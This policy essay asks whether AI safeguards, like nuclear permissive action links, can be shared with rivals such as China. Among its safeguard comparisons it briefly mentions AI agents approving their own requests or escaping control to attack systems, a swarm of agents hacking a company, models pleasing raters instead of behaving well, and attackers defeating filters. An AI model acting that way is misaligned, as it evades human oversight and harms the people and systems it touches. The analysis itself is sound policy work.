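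Ding has to show that his explanation fits the cases better than the obvious alternatives. The law explains much of the Pakistani case, but China has the same status as Russia under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty can't explain why the United States treated the two countries differently.

The general state of relations between two countries does not reliably predict whether one will share use-control technology with the other. The United States told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons within months of the Cuban missile crisis, but refused to give them to Pakistan while the two governments were working together against al-Qaeda.

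Fear of what the recipient would do with better control explains surprisingly well which transfers happened. China and Pakistan kept their warheads apart from their missiles, so a lock might have tempted them to put the two together. Russia already had many missiles ready to fire, so better control could hardly have made it much readier. The explanation fails for the Soviet Union in 1962, which also kept warheads in depots but received the information anyway.

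One factor, the size of the danger, fits all four cases. The United States helped the two countries with thousands of warheads and refused the two with far fewer. An official who asked which arsenal was most likely to destroy American cities by mistake would have made the same four choices without considering complexity or trust, the two factors in Ding's explanation.

A broad cost-benefit explanation is hard to refute, because a historian can always decide afterward that the drawbacks must have been greater where the government refused. Ding's explanation makes a more specific prediction about what went wrong in the conversations between scientists, so interviews can provide evidence against it.

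### How well the comparison holds up

Most of the argument depends on the only three cases that involve complex technology. If separate coin tosses decided whether each country had some factor unrelated to sharing, the chance that Russia had it while China and Pakistan both lacked it would be 1 in 8 (½ × ½ × ½). Someone who checked eight such factors would on average find one that matched all three outcomes.

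Russia differed from China and Pakistan in many ways besides scientific contact. It was moving and dismantling thousands of warheads during an economic collapse, and its institutes needed American contracts. Its scientists partly blamed Soviet isolation for the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster, so they were keen to compare safety practices with foreigners. They also met the Americans as near equals. Hecker (2026) counts 1,054 nuclear tests by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China, and writes that China would clearly have had more to learn.

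Complexity also changed along with almost everything else. The simple lock dates from the early 1960s, and the complex technologies date from the 1990s and later. Between those periods, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and lawyers and congressional committees gained more influence over nuclear cooperation. The comparison can't separate the effect of complexity from the effect of the period, because no American administration of the 1990s offered a rival a simple lock when scientists on the two sides distrusted each other too much to discuss it.

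China is nearly a counterexample to Ding's theory. Its scientists asked Danny Stillman for older PAL technology, which should have been easy to share according to the theory, but they didn't get it. A defender could reply that the basic idea had been public since 1961, so whatever the Chinese still needed from an American was probably the harder part, such as how to fit a lock into a particular warhead. This is reasonable, but it means that complexity depends on what the recipient already knows as well as on the device.

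The outcomes are not quite comparable either. The United States refused to give China and Pakistan locks, but there is no public evidence that it gave Russia one. Russia received containers, help with dismantlement and joint work on monitoring stored warheads, all of it unclassified. Apparently none of the three countries learned how a modern American PAL works inside, so on that measure their outcomes do not differ.

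The theory works better when applied to pieces of knowledge instead of countries. Pakistan probably heard the principles of a PAL but not the details. The Soviet Union heard the principles in 1962, but nobody told it how to protect a lock against tampering. Russia and the United States exchanged fairly detailed knowledge about storage and dismantlement, where their scientists had worked together, but apparently none about the inside of a lock. In each case, easy knowledge was shared more fully than hard knowledge, as Ding would expect.

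### Whether trust came first

Ding assumes that trust between scientists makes governments better able to share, but governments also decide how much trust scientists can build. Chinese physicists had been coming to work at the Los Alamos accelerator since the early 1980s, and in June 1988 Yu Min, the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos with four colleagues from the Chinese weapons program. American and Soviet scientists carried out their first joint nuclear test two months later. An observer in 1990 who knew only about these contacts would have struggled to predict that the Russians would develop much closer ties with the American laboratories than the Chinese would.

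The difference grew after 1994. Some senior officials supported Hecker's idea of a program with China like the one with Russia, but most officials in Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to missile and nuclear programs in Pakistan and North Korea. Officials kept the program narrow, and Hecker's laboratory lost touch with China's weapons scientists. U.S. reluctance to share therefore helped cause the weak cooperation that, in Ding's account, made sharing so difficult.

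This also makes it doubtful that Washington wanted to share in all four cases. Kennedy's officials and those who signed the agreement with Russia did. The Clinton administration debated locks for China without any publicly known decision in favor, and the Bush administration decided against giving them to Pakistan. A theory about feasibility is most useful when a government has decided to help and then finds that it can't, and neither the China case nor the Pakistan case clearly fits that description.

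The Russian scientists gave politics a good deal of credit. Rady Ilkaev listed three reasons the work went so quickly: the specialists were excited to meet, they were solving problems of national importance, and the top leaders of both countries had approved it. Kassianova and Hecker (2023), in *The Human Dimension*, call personal relationships and trust integral to the cooperation. They are probably right, but people who spent years building those friendships would be likely to say so anyway. Ding also relies on interviews, so his evidence may have some of the same bias.

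The scientists did not always get what they wanted, even when they trusted each other. The Russian side believed the United States would supply modern high-speed computers for the joint work. A senior American energy official tried to arrange it, but the State and Commerce Departments would not allow the transfer, and this remained a sore point for years. The warhead agreement expired in 2005, even though the scientists knew each other better than ever. According to CISAC's account, written by participants, the governments ended the cooperation and the scientists were ready to resume it.

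Trust between scientists therefore seems to have helped, and may have been necessary for the most sensitive work, but it was not enough. Cooperation between Russia and China, which Ding does not compare, suggests the same. Their weapons laboratories were still working together in 2020, when the Chinese academy sent medical supplies to the Russian laboratories' home cities, yet nobody has shown that this long contact led Russia to share locks. Cases in which a country other than the United States was the giver would best test whether the pattern merely reflects American politics, but the evidence on them is poor.

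### What France adds

Ding mentions France, but it is not one of his four cases. He quotes John Morse, a Pentagon official who wrote in 1971 that he found it "hard to understand" why the United States hadn't pressed the subject of weapon safety with France before. Morse thought Americans should work on safety with allies at all times, and sometimes with potential enemies.

The United States helped France more closely than it helped the Soviet Union, even though the French arsenal was small and belonged to an ally. This counts against the idea that Washington helped only where the danger to American cities was greatest. The French case also supports the claim about tacit knowledge, because negative guidance depended on face-to-face contact.

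The order of events fits the theory less well. France had broken off nuclear safety talks in the 1960s, so there was little established trust when Nixon decided to help. Political leaders made the cooperation possible, and the scientists then met several times a year and presumably came to trust each other. When Kissinger wanted to keep the French waiting, the more sensitive help stalled. Presidents and their advisers determined when the scientists could meet, though trust may have determined how much they could say once they did.

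### Responses since 2024

So far, writers have mostly applied the theory rather than tested it on new cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes the two key conditions as complexity and mutual trust, and treats them as lessons for newer technologies. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, but it bases this on the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union. That is the wrong example, because the first locks were simple enough to share without such contact, and the evidence that a track record helps comes from Russia in the 1990s.

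In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding concluded that countries should build up contacts between their scientists before they need them, because the chance to cooperate may come suddenly. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had been able to build trust at lower levels during the Cold War.

### Contacts that also leak

Ding recognizes that secrets can leak through the same contacts that spread safety knowledge. When American engineers explained to the Russians how to dissolve explosive stuck to warhead parts, they also revealed something about how American warheads aged. Both sides were willing to have this exchange because they expected to gain more than they lost.

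The balance was harder to judge with China, because Americans who taught good habits for keeping warheads safe could hardly avoid teaching habits useful for designing them. Hecker believes that Chinese scientists cared less about particular American designs than about how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer codes. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along lines similar to the American laboratories and gave it a graduate school, partly to avoid losing tacit knowledge with the older generation.

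Officials can reduce the risk by limiting exchanges to harmless subjects, but then the people who most need to trust each other may never meet. In 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that only about 100 of the Chinese academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, the subject Washington was most willing to discuss. Hu wanted to work together on fundamental science instead, which would have put the Americans in contact with many more Chinese weapons scientists. He said frankly that it would also improve China's science at a lower cost.

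## The argument over sharing AI safeguards with rivals, 2020–2026

In 2020 Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI," a remark Ding later quoted. Matheny was the founding director of a center on security and technology at Georgetown University and a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president. His work on the commission dealt with allies, which he discussed in May on the podcast Eye on AI (2020). The comparison with PALs also raised the possibility of sharing AI safeguards with rivals.

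The NSCAI took up the comparison cautiously in its 2021 final report. The chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, proposed research on ways to stop an unauthorized person from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon. It said the United States could, if appropriate, share the results with Russia and China to keep such weapons from spreading or getting out of control. The commission thought both countries were likely to test their AI weapons less rigorously than the United States did.

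A note to the chapter cited PALs as the precedent but expressed doubt that AI had an equivalent. An equivalent would have to make unauthorized or accidental escalation less likely without greatly improving the weapon's performance. If one were developed, the note said, the government should decide case by case whether to share it. The idea was evidently minor, since NSCAI's web summary keeps the research proposal but omits both the sentence about sharing and the note. Yet most of the later argument has been about whether AI has such an equivalent.

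Writers on AI have sometimes got the nuclear history wrong. The commission's note dates the sharing with the Soviet Union to the 1970s, about a decade too late. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, get the decade right but write that the United States shared "basic designs," when the Soviets seem to have received only the idea. Describing an idea in a speech is a much weaker precedent for handing over a working method than sharing a design would be.

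Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under President Biden, uses the same period to argue for withholding. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that the superpowers never assisted each other's nuclear weapons programs, so the United States and China should not help each other develop advanced AI. Kennedy's officials would have agreed that the superpowers should not assist each other's weapons programs, but they did not regard telling Moscow about locks as assistance of that kind. It is much less clear whether anyone can separate an AI safeguard from the rest of the system in the same way.

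### Why a country might want its rival's AI to be safer

The original argument for sharing PALs also applies to AI. If a Chinese AI model helped a terrorist make a pathogen, the disease would not stay in China. In November 2026, Representative James Walkinshaw made a similar point about cyberattacks, saying that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026).

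Supporters also expect the United States to learn something in return, whereas officials in Washington in 1962 did not expect to learn from Soviet nuclear locks. All three of the Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required developers to report some kinds of incident, and RAND suggested that this experience could help Americans design their own reporting system.

Former American officials add that safety talks would show Washington where China is advancing and where it is vulnerable (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Danny Stillman's trips to China's nuclear laboratories had the same attraction. Chinese officials presumably see that they would also learn about American AI, which may be one reason they want talks. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has written that the challenge is "not whether to cooperate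 but where."

### How a safeguard can improve the model it protects

A January 2025 RAND commentary explains that an AI equivalent of the permissive action link (PAL) may be hard to find because many AI safeguards are dual use.

The first is training on human ratings. People score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like those that score well. The method can teach a model to refuse to help a poisoner, but it also makes the model better at doing what ordinary users want. A company that taught a rival to train refusals this way would find it hard to avoid also teaching the rival how to make its model more useful.

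Tests for dangerous abilities present a different problem. To measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack, researchers need realistic tasks and a way to score the results, but someone who wants to train a model to attack computers needs the same two things.

RAND's last example is interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. In a few cases it has inspired changes to the basic components of AI systems that made them more efficient. These changes are especially useful to developers short of computing power, as Chinese companies are under American export controls on chips. But because there have been only a few such cases, the argument for withholding the whole field is weaker than it is for training on ratings, where the benefit is almost automatic.

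A safer system may also tempt its owner to use it more boldly, which is a version of the readiness argument about locks. RAND compares AI safeguards to seatbelts and brakes that let someone drive faster, and is particularly concerned about military systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable. If a safeguard cuts the chance of a serious failure by 25% per use, the expected number of failures still rises if the owner uses the system more than a third more often (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33).

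Whether better safeguards lead an owner to use its AI more depends on what was holding the owner back. Chinese companies already offer their models to the public, so better safeguards are unlikely to increase that use much. But a safeguard might persuade an army that does not yet trust AI to choose targets to start using it, much as it might persuade a government that keeps its warheads in a depot to deploy them. The readiness argument is therefore a stronger reason for Washington to be careful with military safeguards than to withhold a chatbot filter.

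Supporters of sharing reply that China's researchers are good enough to find most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts that this is partly true but argues that a lead of even a few months could be valuable, especially if AI progress speeds up. McGuire puts China eight months behind the United States and says that AI models, which he calls the most powerful hacking weapons ever created, double in capability every four months. By those figures, American models are four times as capable as Chinese ones, and a shared method that saved Chinese developers one month would reduce that to about 3.4 times.

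That is a real drawback of sharing, but if Chinese researchers would take a year to find a safeguard themselves, withholding it leaves their models without it for that year and Americans exposed to whatever those models do. RAND's answer works best for methods that mainly improve performance. If a method mainly prevents disasters, the United States should want to avoid the delay.

### Four risks and four kinds of cooperation

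Bucknall and colleagues try to identify which kinds of joint work on AI safety would be least dangerous for rivals. They consider four risks. Cooperation might advance AI capabilities worldwide, or help one rival catch up with the other. It might expose secrets, including ones unrelated to AI, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. It might also let a partner do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Pakistani officials had feared that an American nuclear lock might contain something similar.

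They then apply these risks to four areas:

| Area | What the rivals would work on | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it | Inspectors may learn how a data center protects itself, and a partner may build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Written rules and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident | A country may shape the standard to favor its own companies |
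| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | The same equipment can help build stronger or harmful systems, and a partner may tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves | Ways of getting the best performance out of a model can also improve it, and some tests require national secrets |

Verification is well suited to cooperation because it confirms what a developer has already said, without necessarily revealing anything new about how to build a model. The paper compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The partners could make backdoors harder to hide by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols are also well suited because they consist mostly of what everyone involved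 already knows.

Evaluations are riskier partly because testers who share their techniques for getting a fair result may also be sharing ways to improve models. For example, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it perform much better on many tasks, and some developers have since written that instruction into their products. According to the paper, there is less danger in testing whether a model produces false or biased content, or in testing the systems that monitor models.

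The paper ranks areas by risk and leaves it to others to assess the benefits, so its ranking can't determine what rivals should do. A protocol that contains only common knowledge is safe to share because a rival would learn very little from it. American officials made a similar choice with China in the 1990s, when they limited the laboratories to safeguards for nuclear material.

The case for sharing verification technology is stronger. Rivals have a reason to develop it together, because neither would trust a monitoring device that the other had designed alone. Russia would not put American monitors beside its warheads, but Russian engineers built their own, and the two countries tested each other's devices.

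### Acting in parallel

Matt Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed a way of sharing that does not depend on a deal. He calls it "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two governments would also tell each other about new threats and about ways to find and limit dangerous abilities. This exchange would help both sides build safer systems and make each less likely to assume that the other had abandoned safety in order to win.

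Sheehan recognizes that a test for a dangerous ability can be close to instructions for building it. He suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. These numbers are only an illustration, since there is no agreed way to measure either one, and most real disagreements will be about techniques whose two effects look closer in size. If the details seem too risky to share, officials can discuss the general approach to testing instead.

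MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, adopt Sheehan's approach and call for regular meetings of technical experts, with no bargaining. Their example is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made his restraint conditional on the other's. The approach has much in common with McNaughton's 1962 speech, which also asked nothing of the Soviet government.

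Sheehan thinks trust between the two governments is unrealistic but unnecessary, because an expert can usually tell in conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Ding's theory implies that sharing without trust will work for simple safeguards and become difficult for complex ones. An American who distrusts a Chinese colleague can describe in general terms how to test a model for knowledge of pathogens, but will probably be vague about which questions worked best. Sheehan's fallback, to discuss only the general approach, would then become normal practice.

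Some critics reject cooperation altogether. *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), a Force Distance Times article on the website of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls AI engagement with China a zero-sum game. As a warning, it cites a 2006 technology agreement that put an American reactor design, the Westinghouse AP1000, at the center of China's nuclear power plans. The case is a fair reminder that China learns from what it buys. But a reactor is a whole product, so selling one is closer to selling a missile than to describing a use-control lock.

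McGuire would accept talks limited to safety, but he expects Beijing to use them to get technology. He wants the United States to tighten its export controls at the same time, which he thinks could extend its AI lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks China will not accept real limits on its AI until it fears falling much further behind. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* also supports talks but opposes signing any agreement, citing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale.

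Both warnings concern agreements, and they are weaker as arguments against one-sided sharing. If China broke a promise to limit its models, the United States would have held back for nothing. But if China did not use a safeguard that the United States had explained, the United States would have lost only what the explanation revealed. McGuire's expectation that Beijing will try to obtain technology is still a good reason to decide in advance what the American experts may say.

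His combination of pressure and talks may also make the talks less useful. Chinese state media have accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. An official who believes that will suspect that any safeguard the Americans recommend is meant to slow China down. MacCarthy and Schonander want Washington to keep export controls out of the safety talks and not to use the talks to limit what Chinese models can do. That would help, although Chinese officials will still have the controls in mind during the talks.

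### Three safeguards compared

The first locks on nuclear weapons were easy to share because an official could explain them without explaining how a warhead worked. Similarly, only some AI safeguards can be explained without explaining the system they protect.

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons could be applied almost unchanged to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent could not delete a hospital's records or move a large sum of money until two people approved. To explain this rule to a rival, an American company would have to reveal which actions need approval and who gives it, but nothing about how its model works. The rule would protect the rival against one careless or malicious employee without making its model more capable.

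A two-person rule is harder to operate for AI agents than for nuclear weapons. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 1% of them need approval, two people have to read 100 requests a day, and they may start approving them without much thought. The software also has to enforce the rule against the agent itself, whereas a PAL doesn't have to guard against the warhead. An agent that can find a password may be able to approve its own request.

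A misuse filter checks what users ask an AI model and what the model answers, and blocks, for example, instructions for growing a pathogen. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. If researchers have already published a method for building filters, an American who points it out to a Chinese developer reveals nothing, just as American diplomats revealed nothing by drawing attention to McNaughton's speech.

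A good filter also depends on examples of dangerous questions and a record of the tricks that defeated earlier versions. A company has reason to keep both secret, because they would help an attacker. The rival can do without them at first and collect its own. It gains the ability to offer a strong model to the public with less risk, which is worth money, and a tool that will block any subject its owner chooses.

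The filter protects a model only while the developer runs it on its own computers. Almost all Chinese models are open source, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, so people can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. Someone who does that can leave the filter out. Similarly, a Soviet lock in the launch equipment would not have protected a warhead once a thief had removed it.

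A safeguard built into a model's training stays with the model when someone downloads it, although a determined user may be able to train some of it away. The basic idea of rewarding the model for refusing dangerous requests is easy to explain but hard to put into practice. Engineers have to choose the examples, decide how to score borderline answers, and notice when a model has learned to please its raters instead of behaving well. Much of this is tacit knowledge, and an American who taught it properly would also be teaching a rival how to make a model follow instructions in general.

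This is the AI safeguard most like a modern PAL deep inside a warhead. It is more dangerous to share than a PAL because better training makes a model more useful, whereas a PAL does not make the explosion more powerful. A developer who has learned a training method can also apply it to every later model. But the method is easier to share, because an American engineer could probably explain it without seeing the Chinese model, while American advisers on locks would have needed to know something about the Chinese warhead.

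Even negative guidance, a possible compromise, could help a rival catch up. An American company could tell a Chinese one that a certain way of training models to refuse had failed, without saying what had worked. French weapons scientists wanted that kind of help because it could save them months, and a few months is most of the lead RAND hopes to preserve by withholding safeguards. Chinese open-source models would benefit most from safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded, but American companies have the most reason to keep those to themselves.

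### Whoever holds the code

A lock on a nuclear weapon prevents anyone without the code from using it. After 1989, sharing American locks with China would have helped the leaders who had sent the army into Beijing keep control of the country's nuclear weapons. Americans who favored sharing could accept that because a better-guarded warhead does little to help a ruler control the population.

Control over AI is more useful to a ruler than control over nuclear weapons. RAND points out that training on human ratings can steer a model toward freedom and equality or toward Communist Party ideology, depending on who sets the ratings. China has required public AI services to pass a security assessment since 2023. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that regulators began to withhold approval until models also satisfied them on "core socialist values." An American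 method that made models follow their developers' rules more reliably would also make Chinese models follow those values more reliably.

Rulers also depend on people who can refuse orders, like the general who would not lead his troops into Beijing. If a government can use AI systems that reliably obey, it needs fewer generals, police officers and censors, and has less reason to fear that they will refuse on moral grounds. Safety researchers aim to build systems that do what their rightful controllers want, and a dictator would want the same kind of obedience.

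Supporters of sharing can answer that China built its censorship without American help. Sheehan writes that the first Chinese AI regulations were about preserving existing controls on information, and those controls already work. This is true, but it also weakens the case for sharing. If China can already make its models follow political restrictions, it can probably train them to refuse questions about pathogens by similar means, and would then have less need of American safeguards.

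A better answer is that a powerful AI system that nobody controls, or that a criminal group has taken over, would not make anyone in China freer and could do great harm outside the country. Kennedy's officials faced a similar choice with a dictatorship that had thousands of nuclear weapons, and they preferred that Moscow control them. This argument is convincing when the danger is a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, but much less so when the safeguard mainly makes a system more obedient, because outsiders gain little when a surveillance program follows orders more reliably.

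Washington can therefore meet part of the objection by choosing what to share. A filter that covers only biological weapons gives a ruler little help against critics, although engineers can adapt the method to other subjects. Training methods that make models more obedient in general give a ruler the most help and also reveal the most about American models. Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action may even make it slightly harder for one official to misuse a system, unless both approvers answer to the same ruler.

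## What AI rivals have shared so far, 2024–2026

There is no public evidence that the American or Chinese government has given the other a working AI safeguard. The two governments have exchanged warnings and statements of principle, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. AI companies have shared much more, including finished filters and testing tools. They published most of it, so Chinese developers could use it as soon as anyone else.

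### Talks between Washington and Beijing

| Meeting | Result | What passed between the governments |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks on AI | Views on the risks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear use | A principle |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to start a new dialogue | No known technique |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | First session of the dialogue and a decision to create an incident channel | A promise of future warnings |
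| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, agreement on human involvement in major military action | A principle |

The Geneva talks followed a November 2023 agreement to discuss AI risks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, whose engineers built the first PALs, calls the results modest. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. But China's science ministry and internet regulator took part in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, so the Chinese side probably included someone who could follow a technical explanation.

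Presidents Biden and Xi themselves made the November 2024 statement. As of July 2026, it was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Neither government had to explain how its nuclear command worked to make the statement. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, and the two countries went more than two years without official talks on AI (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

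The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have led an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. Edelman, an American participant, describes its context in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest." Such meetings can prepare officials to talk, but there is no sign that participants have used this one to transfer a safeguard.

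Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that might threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). American controls on chip exports stayed off the agenda (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), as MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended.

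Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the channel in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two texts, which say the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits" but do not mention sharing a method. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is."

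Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This would be the first official exchange to come close to sharing a technique. Bessent did not say what he meant by "best practices", which could range from a general recommendation to test for dangerous abilities to the actual test questions. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list model testing as a subject.

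After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the agreement covered major military operations, a much narrower promise. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. As of early December, neither had announced that the exchange on testing had taken place.

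### What the incident channel would carry

A warning can protect the country that receives it without revealing how the sender's safeguards work. If an American AI agent escaped control and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick message from Washington might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Tsinghua researcher Sun Chenghao said the two countries could set up an alert system without first trusting each other, because they only had to accept that they shared vulnerabilities.

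The governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what the recipient should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents was more specific about what each side had to report, and a possible nuclear detonation is easier to recognize than a serious AI incident. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. A government might treat such an incident as a national security threat or as a matter for the two companies.

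Officials would also have to learn of the incident in time. The developer will usually know first, but Lim and Kok report that the proposal gave companies no role. A direct line also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade.

### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed in 2027 while Britain chairs the G20, whose members include China and the United States. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors.

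So far no other government has signed up to these principles. But Burnham also offered other countries the "capabilities and expertise" of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

Some of the institute's methods are already available. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free software framework for testing AI models. A Chinese laboratory can download Inspect and write its own tests without the institute's permission. Help from the institute's staff would be more useful, because they could explain why a result was misleading or a test was too easy. However, Britain has not said whether its offer includes China.

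### Sharing between American companies

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could make a model unsafe, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Four American developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year.

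The agreement mostly covers warnings. A member that discovers a new way to get past filters can tell the others before criminals find it, so that each company can repair its own system. The members do not publish what they send, so outsiders cannot tell how often they use the arrangement or whether a warning has ever led to a repair. No Chinese company belongs to the Forum.

AI rivals came closer to sharing a technique in the case of a safeguard against nuclear misuse. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American nuclear weapons complex, on a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency's experts supplied indicators that separate dangerous conversations from harmless ones about, say, reactors or medicine, and Anthropic turned the indicators into software. In early tests, the filter sorted 96%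 of conversations correctly. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Forum. A competitor could follow the same procedure with the same agency, though it would still have to build and test its own filter. A Chinese company would need help from China's weapons experts to follow the procedure.

OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models in the summer of 2025, and each relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests. They published their results in August. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found OpenAI's o3 model at least as well behaved as Anthropic's own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models made few false statements in a test for invented facts but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

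Each company therefore learned about weaknesses its own tests might have missed, without handing over its training methods or the model itself. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models for breaking its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety testing. This is a small piece of evidence that companies can separate safety work from the rest of their competition, at least when both work under the same government.

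### Safeguards that anyone can download

Open releases have shared more AI safeguards with other countries than any negotiation has. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a small AI model that labels users' questions and other models' answers as safe or unsafe. OpenAI followed in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks each message against a policy written by the operator, who can change the rules without retraining the model. Both releases transferred working technology, which goes well beyond what American officials told the Soviet Union about nuclear weapon locks.

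Developers have also published methods without the finished product. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic explain how to build a filter in these steps:

1. Write rules in ordinary language about what a model may and may not discuss.
2. Have an AI model produce many examples on both sides of the line, in different styles and languages.
3. Train one filter on questions and another on answers.
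4. Let the second filter stop an answer while the model is still writing it.

In tests with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get forbidden answers, Anthropic's filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the model refuse slightly more ordinary requests and raised the cost of running it by about 24%. Another company could repeat the procedure from the paper, but Anthropic did not share the finished filters.

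It had good reason to, because an attacker with a copy of a filter could practice evading it in private. OpenAI similarly released gpt-oss-safeguard, which it describes as an open version of an approach it uses internally, but has not released the internal tool. Most of what the developers withhold is what they have learned from real attacks and how they train their best models.

Commercial motives also limit what companies share. In 2024 OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for not showing users the full reasoning of its o1 model. Developers also fear distillation, in which rivals train models on the answers of better ones. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this in "malicious campaigns," and China rejected the accusation as groundless. While that dispute lasts, American companies are unlikely to show Chinese engineers more about how their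 models work than they have already published.

### What the law has stopped

American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Warning a competitor about a flaw in a filter carries little legal risk, because it doesn't fix a price or keep a product off the market. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission took a similar view of sharing information on cyberattacks, and a 2015 law added specific protection for it. An agreement to delay new models until every company had the same safeguard would be riskier, because it would restrict what customers could buy.

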